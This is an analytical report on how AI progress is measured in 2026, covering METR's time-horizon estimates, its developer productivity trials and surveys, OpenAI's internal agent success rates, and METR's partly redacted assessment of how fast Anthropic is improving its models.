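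Failed human attempts are another possible source of error. Outside the shortest tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in only 286, and METR calculates task lengths from the successes alone. METR says it does this because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Counting the failures would increase the estimated task lengths and raise the horizons. If people failed more often on long tasks, as seems likely, recent models' horizons would rise the most. Leaving the failures out would then make progress look slower than it was, while the critics suspect that the data make it look faster.

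Witkin also used METR's public repository to look for tasks that models might have seen in training. Of the 46 groups of tasks taken from HCAST, the main source of the original suite, Witkin could identify 35. Eleven of those had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. METR keeps most of its tasks private to reduce this risk. The repair jobs on METR's own software were not public, and models did about as well on them as their time horizons predicted when task length was measured by the contractors' times. There were too few of these jobs to rule out some inflation, but a model that had only memorised answers should have done much worse.

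When others reran the published code without the tasks that take less than a minute, the slope relating task length to success was almost the same, but length explained only about half of the variation in success rates instead of 83%. Kwa and colleagues ran their own version of this check, using only the longer tasks and models from 2023 onwards, and found a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the full data. Outsiders also counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that take between one and four hours, the range that the leading models' horizons passed through during 2025. So the long-term trend held up well, but the month-by-month changes that attracted so much attention depended on very few tasks.

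METR also found similar exponential growth outside its own task suite, including in fields other than software. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days. Kwa and colleagues distrust that figure because the benchmark's time estimates seem too low for its easiest tasks, which makes the older models look weaker than they were.

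### The November 2026 update

METR could restore some precision only by adding longer tasks, but timing people on these is expensive, and few experienced programmers could spare the month of work that a 160-hour task takes. Lee calculates that one attempt at such a task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of pay.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The release includes the method and robustness checks along with the results, so it has much more analysis than a release that only adds a new point to the chart.

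The update includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

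These results support the claim that progress remains fast on work that a program can check, which is also the work companies can most easily train models to do. People often draw a broader conclusion from the chart. A score of zero useful designs doesn't show how quickly models are improving at design, because a model that was nearly good enough would score the same as a hopeless one. METR would need a finer scale, or results from several generations of models, to measure that improvement.

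## Developer productivity trials and staff surveys

Time horizons describe what a model can do on its own. How much AI speeds up the people who use it also matters for the pace of progress, because some of those people build AI. METR has run two trials with software developers to measure this effect. It warns readers not to trust the raw results of the later trial, and it has similar doubts about the staff surveys that AI companies use instead.

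### The slowdown of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's original trial, which involved 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each one. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, and they worked on 246 tasks that took about two hours each. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

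The programmers in the study took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues cautioned that the slowdown did not show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail in this one. The programmers knew their code unusually well, only 44% had used Cursor before, and the models are now long out of date. How badly the programmers judged the effect still matters. After about 15 tasks each, some with AI and some without, they were wrong about whether it had helped.

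### The tasks that developers withheld

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, this time for $50 an hour. In February, METR (2026) published the raw estimates along with a warning that they were an unreliable guide to AI's effect:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
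|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's main concern was that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." The lower pay probably made developers choosier too.

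Withholding tasks can hide a speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 12 minutes each on seven of them and three hours each on the other three. Using it on all ten would cut the total from 40 hours to 29.6, a saving of 26%. But if the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of only 5%. The coin flip can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

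Now suppose AI improves until it saves three hours on five of the ten tasks, and the developer withholds all five. The true saving has risen to 40%, but the trial still measures 5%. Repeating the trial every year could therefore show no progress while AI was getting much more useful.

METR published the data from both trials, but reanalysis can't recover tasks that were never submitted. Readers can only make assumptions about them. If the missing tasks would have made up a quarter of the new developers' work, and AI would have halved the time they took, the true saving would be about 16% instead of 4%. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI.

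METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up. For most of the other faults it found, it is harder to tell which way they bias the estimates. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI was too short, which would also make the speed-up look smaller.

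The data still support the conclusion that AI helped these developers more in late 2025 than it had early that year. The estimate for returning developers is consistent with AI having no effect, but it is far from the original 19% slowdown. If both intervals are 95% confidence intervals and the errors in the two trials are independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The comparison is rough because six of the original developers did not return, but the missing people and tasks should have made the gap smaller. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

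Online posts soon presented METR's follow-up as a firmer finding than it was. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts announcing that new METR research had shown an 18% productivity boost. That figure was for ten returning developers, and the posts left out both the 4% figure for the 47 new developers and METR's warning.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from withholding any, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also reduce withholding, but even more people might refuse to join.

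Data from ordinary use has the opposite bias. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long the work in seven staff members' Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. But people use Claude Code for tasks where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out work done without it. METR treats the result as a soft upper bound. The range between it and the trial's lower bound is too wide to support many conclusions.

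### A survey designed to rule something out

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which were poor in the 2025 trial. How a company asks the question can make these estimates worse.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. According to Anthropic, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

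METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey provided little evidence of how high the risk was. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic told staff in the opening lines that it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk category in or out, and the crucial table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead staff to play down the model's capabilities.

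Five people nevertheless gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the other 11 in the same way, so it would have missed anyone who had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but checking only the inconvenient answers is a form of selection. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

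METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its reasons were not in the risk report. They included its own tests and months of public use of the model without any credible report of such automation. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

This survey could have made the model look weaker than it was. Polls about productivity are more likely to make a model look stronger than it is, so readers can't adjust everything that AI company staff report in the same way.

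### Three times the speed, less than twice the value

Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, of whom 129 were academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of what they produced, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

These answers can all be right, as METR (2026) explains in a note on how people change their work when AI makes some of it faster. In a version of its example adapted to a 40-hour week, an engineer spends half the week writing documents, which take an hour each, and half making code changes, which take five hours each, and so produces 20 documents and four code changes. If AI cuts a code change to one hour and the engineer still divides the week equally, the engineer produces 20 of each.

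The new week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the engineer can truthfully report a threefold speed-up. But the old week's work would now take 24 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of only 1.67 times. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so that more of one adds less value without more of the other, it rises by a factor of 2.24.

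The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a month might now take an afternoon but add almost nothing to the project.

METR's survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them better calibrated, or it may have made them too cautious.

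### From one person's speed to a company's progress

Even an accurate measure of each person's output would not show how much more a team produces. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies. After they adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and requests to merge code by 23%, but teams did not close tracked tasks at a statistically significantly different speed. Merging a request took 49% longer because people had to review the extra code. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With agents that worked alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741%, but software releases rose by only 20%.

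For an AI company there is one more step, from a team's output to better models, which also takes computing power. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all share his view, has tried to connect these quantities for Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a researcher used to spend a share β of the time on coding, and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model gives

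gain in researcher output = (gain in code)^β

With β at one half, eight times the code means 2.83 times the research output. Kwa then uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research and development depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power held constant, the 2.83 becomes a 1.77-fold increase in pace, so an eightfold increase in code is compatible with progress less than twice as fast.

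The result assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code. The gain in researcher output falls to about 2x if AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job and helps less with the most important code. Kwa calls the 1.83 figure sketchy, and the exponents are also guesses. But the calculation can be used to check larger claims.

The largest productivity estimates come from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff. In October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their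 answers and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company.

If the 12 were a true gain in research output, Greenblatt's formula would imply progress 3.9 times as fast. METR estimates from other evidence that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Timing may explain part of the gap, since METR's figure covers a year and staff had the newest model only at the end of it. The poll also covered only people who used that model. But exaggeration and Cadillac tasks probably explain much of the gap.

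In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that staff using Claude Mythos Preview estimated it made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considers this very unlikely and wants Anthropic to publish the question it asked staff and how long they spent answering it.

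The rise from four times in spring to 12 times in October may not show a trend, even if respondents exaggerated by the same factor both times. The spring figure was a median, while the October figure was an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, and different people may have answered. METR hopes to repeat its own survey with the same participants, and recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed and ask managers as well.

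## OpenAI's figures on AI-assisted research inside the company

OpenAI can judge how much AI helps its researchers from staff polls and from records of the work that researchers hand to AI agents. In posts on 6 September and 18 November 2026, it published success rates and usage figures calculated from these records. Nobody outside the company can recalculate those figures, because OpenAI did not publish the records themselves, which would probably reveal a lot about unreleased models.

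### How OpenAI counted successes

For the September post, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that examines a piece of delegated work and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and followed each group's success rate from January to July. It counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning definite evidence of how the work turned out. It also dropped uncertain verdicts and left off its main chart any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

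Leaving out small samples is sensible, but leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can't judge 30 of them, and the agent succeeds at 32 of the other 70. The published success rate would be 46%. The true rate could range from 32% if the agent failed all the unclear tasks to 62% if it succeeded at all of them. The lower half of that range seems more plausible, because models tend to do worse on work that is hard to check.

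The classifier will also make mistakes. If it misjudged one success in ten and one failure in ten, published rates of 23% and 46% would correspond to true rates of 16% and 45%. A steady error rate would make the improvement look smaller than it was, but a changing one could make it look larger. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work which agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. A newer model's mistakes may be harder to spot. If the classifier still misjudged one success in ten at the later date but counted two failures in ten as successes, the true rate would have risen to only 37%.

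In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The main figures in the November post cover work that agents completed on their own, so readers can't put the two posts' success rates on one trend line.

### What agents could do by October

The November post, as OpenAI summarises it, reports large gains in seven months:

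| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. These are OpenAI's rates for five kinds of task, two of them as given in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report:

| Kind of task | Success rate |
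|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving finished models (inference) | 25% |

For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may come from task length, since checking on a training run could take less time than writing inference code. Separating the effect of task length from that of the kind of work would require success rates broken down by both.

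In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its November figures, the unaided success rate was 35% on tasks of no more than eight hours. This is compatible with the announcement because the definition allows human direction and sets no success rate, but such a loose definition makes it hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal.

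Agent use grew even faster than success. By October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The median researcher's daily usage, valued at OpenAI's customer prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it reached $23,000.

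These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, which is easy to confuse with how much they achieved. OpenAI's September post reported that agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described this as "more than three days of research output". But an agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a full workday to OpenAI's count. Spending can also jump when staff get a new model, particularly if its list price is higher. Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI, guesses that the steep rise from late July came from early access to GPT-6 Astra.

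OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as these measures. As agents take over the work that is easiest to automate, the remaining work will increasingly determine how fast research moves. The number of experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025.

### How the choice of tasks changes the average

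Infobae reports a warning from OpenAI that part of the rise in success may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This would be a composition effect. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the average is 50%. If they then make 70% of the tasks easy, the average becomes

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

Success has risen by 12 points although the agents are no better at anything.

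The same arithmetic can hide an improvement. Suppose agents improve and now succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Researchers respond by giving them more of the hard tasks, so that only 30% of their tasks are now easy. The average success rate falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30%, or 48%, even though the agents improved by 10 points on both kinds of task.

OpenAI removes one source of this problem by reporting short and long tasks separately. But tasks that take people the same time can be much harder or easier for an AI. At the fixed rates of 80% and 20%, OpenAI's increase from 23% to 46% would require the share of easy tasks to rise from 5% to 43%. Agents were also doing 11 times as much work in October as in May, so most of October's tasks had no counterpart in the spring. That makes such a shift more plausible, though it sounds extreme for seven months.

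Some evidence suggests that the mix of tasks became easier. OpenAI reports that in January researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they were using them much more for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates. If, for example, agents succeeded at 75% of such work and 30% of everything else, an increase in its share from 10% to 30% would raise the average from 34.5% to 43.5% with no improvement in the agents. That 9-point increase would be about 40% of the 23-point rise.

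OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks. Documented work on safety and alignment also grew by 77% between January and September, but it is unknown how well agents do this work compared with other research.

Heavy users can also shift the average success rate. Between September and October, usage rose by 62% for the median researcher and by 105% at the 90th percentile. If heavy users are better at choosing and explaining tasks, the average will rise as they account for more of the sessions, even if no individual's success rate changes.

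The standard correction is to hold the mix of tasks constant. OpenAI could calculate the success rate for each kind of task in March and in October, then average each month's rates using the same weights. Publishing the rates and the number of tasks behind them would let readers choose their own weights without exposing any researcher's work.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

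OpenAI also surveyed 101 people in its research organisation about how much they valued the agents. According to iXBT, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. On a separate question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power.

Asking people about a trade is better than asking how much faster they work, because they have to consider what they would lose. The answers also imply surprisingly modest gains. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make progress 1.32 times as fast. The answer about computing power implies only 1.17 times.

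Both figures are far below the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic staff estimated in their Slack poll. They may be too low, because anyone who lost the frontier agents could presumably still use older ones, or too high, if respondents imagined losing their least productive colleagues. The two questions also gave different speed-ups, when they should have given the same one if people had answered consistently and the formula were right, so neither figure should be treated as precise.

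Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This shows what most of them prefer but not how much faster research is going.

Researchers also told OpenAI where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Staff working on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

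These accounts suggest that AI is beginning to help design research as well as carry it out. But they depend on people's memories and on how those people divide credit, and a few interviews can't show how often AI helps with design.

### OpenAI's own capabilities index

The November post also reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own figure is 14 points a year since late 2024.

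The 17% difference in slope may not mean that progress is faster inside OpenAI than the public record shows. The periods are different, and TechRadar notes that OpenAI's index includes tests it developed itself. OpenAI also says that its models score higher on its own index than on the original, according to iXBT. A constant advantage would not affect the slope, but one that grew by 2.4 points a year would account for the whole difference. This could happen if OpenAI trains its models for skills that its internal tests measure. Scores for the same models on both indices would show whether the advantage grew this way.

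### Google's chart and Naam's argument

Google published similar data in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its new model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. According to the blogger Zvi, this kind of assessment was new for Google, which said that fast-advancing capabilities required more transparency. Zvi also complains that the report compares Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always wins.

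Google's chart of success by task length covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. So far it has mainly been used to argue about agents' level of performance. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment Naam made for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

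Naam compares these lengths with the 80% time horizons that others have extrapolated from METR's measurements and capabilities-index scores. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its own figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its own. The gap is more than 100-fold for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly automates its own development. Naam concludes that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. Hanania has since cited Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* as a reason to distrust extrapolation from benchmarks.

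OpenAI's two published length bands allow a rough check with the kind of curve METR uses. Taking the middle of the bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the odds of success in October were 0.85 to 1 and 0.54 to 1, a fall of 37% as task length doubled. In March they had fallen by half. Extending the two curves to other lengths gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March horizon | October horizon |
|---|---|---|
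| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% agrees with Naam's, but partly by luck, because this calculation doesn't account for impossible tasks. It also extrapolates the curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the shorter band.

The 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, which supports Naam's claim that it is growing much more slowly than forecast. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 131-day doubling time for models released since 2023. Whether OpenAI's data contradict the benchmark trend therefore depends largely on the success rate chosen. In METR's original data, the horizons grew at almost the same pace at both success rates.

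Unclear requests and broken tools could explain why the 80% horizon has hardly moved. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks would fail whatever the agent did. The agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Correcting for this would double the October horizon from 16 minutes to 33, but that closes little of a 33-fold gap.

Differences in how people timed the tasks could account for much more of the gap. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers on the same repair jobs. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a nine-hour benchmark task might take that person about 30 minutes to an hour and three-quarters. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam estimates that the timing problem accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which would leave a gap of about threefold.

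The way researchers use agents may also lower the measured success rate. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. If a researcher gives one problem to four agents that each have an independent 25% chance of solving it, at least one will succeed 68% of the time. If OpenAI counts the four runs separately, it will record a 25% success rate. But researchers may also keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, in which case agents' success rate on all of the researchers' work would be lower than their rate on the delegated tasks.

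The nine-hour benchmark figure is also uncertain, because it comes from extending a rule of thumb to models whose horizons METR couldn't measure precisely. If five index points equal one doubling, an index score ten points too high quadruples the estimated horizon.

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean AI can reliably do several hours of a company's ordinary research. But this doesn't mean AI is 33 times less capable than the forecasters assumed. METR had warned in January that the measure does not suit every set of tasks, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Naam also acknowledges that the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, had expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones.

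A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 22 months at METR's post-2023 pace, so if the gap stays constant, it would delay the forecast events by less than two years. If it keeps growing, the delay could be much longer. OpenAI's figures aren't enough to determine whether the gap is constant or growing, because the growth rate differs so much between the 50% and 80% horizons.

The AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano moved in the opposite direction to Naam. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they updated their forecasts in November, after METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. Zvi agrees with the direction but worries that some people are overreacting. These updates depend on how quickly models are improving, while Naam's strongest evidence concerns how reliable they are now, so both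 views could be right.

A test of complete research projects would bear more directly on the disagreement. In August, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) described a test in which agents were given the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of computing credit. The title states the conclusion, which rests on a small sample of two papers. But researchers judged the work on questions with no automatic check, the kind on which METR also found models weakest in its November update. Newsroom America explains that the reinforcement learning behind recent gains in coding and mathematics is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

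### Anthropic's figures count something else

Anthropic has also released internal data on AI-assisted research, including previously unreported data in The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Naam considers Anthropic's disclosures less detailed than OpenAI's and wants AI companies to compete on openness.

Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. "Led" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

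Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. For example, if OpenAI's researchers delegated a third of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents completed 46% of those, AI would be doing 15% of that work alone. The true share could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's figure also includes supervised work, which OpenAI's November success rates leave out.

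### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the period between OpenAI's two posts, a dispute arose over how its staff communicate with outside evaluators. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

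Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Neither account suggests that the published success rates are wrong. The dispute matters for checking such figures because evaluators often have to learn from staff which internal results exist before they can ask to see them. If employees become more cautious about those conversations, even for legitimate confidentiality reasons, evaluators will find it harder to notice what a company has left out.

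## METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine the kind of internal research data that OpenAI had only summarised. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then removed most of the key evidence from the published version, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence.

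### How the assessment worked

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and analysed the company's data. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for the analysis.

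METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. This list comes from Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length. Anthropic refused to share a few items that it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving its models and safety work.

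METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It could look at sample tasks, but Anthropic measured the scores itself and METR could not rerun the tests.

METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. These terms gave METR more freedom than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block some conclusions as well as the evidence for them.

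### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the speed-up are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report.

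The redactions therefore weaken some conclusions much more than others:

| METR's conclusion | Evidence the public can see | Evidence Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast as before | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI probably causes most of the current speed-up | Interview excerpts and staff polls | METR's main reasons |
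| No major bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | METR's statement that it found none | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

METR says that the table and its notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but not whether that evidence supported or weakened the conclusions.

### Where the different estimates come from

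The main public evidence for a doubling is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a technical explainer. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so comparisons with the public index are rough.

To measure a speed-up, analysts can fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date T:

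- before T: AECI = a + bt
- after T: AECI = a + bT + rb(t − T)

Here t is time in years, b is the old rate of progress in points a year and r is the speed-up. METR estimates that r is 1.9 with the break in October 2025. The newer line rises by about 29 points a year, so the old rate was about 15. Progress over the past year would have taken nearly two years at the old rate.

METR also reported several other figures:

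| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main fit to Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that fit | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other modelling choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include.

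The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. A benchmark gives a percentage, but the index needs a measure of capability, and the conversion depends on how many tasks are easy, average or very hard. Suppose a model family scores 20%, 50% and 90% on one benchmark in three successive years. The speed-up is the second year's gain in capability divided by the first year's, and it changes a lot with the assumption:

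| Assumed spread of task difficulty | Speed-up in the second year |
|---|---|
| Even, from easiest to hardest | 1.3 |
| Bell curve | 1.5 |
| Logistic, as in the ECI formula | 1.6 |
| Many extreme tasks (a Cauchy distribution) | 2.2 |

If there are many extremely hard tasks, a model must improve a great deal to gain the last few points on a benchmark. METR found that most of its alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well, so it can't tell from the data which one is right. The choice matters most when scores are near 100%, and Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated.

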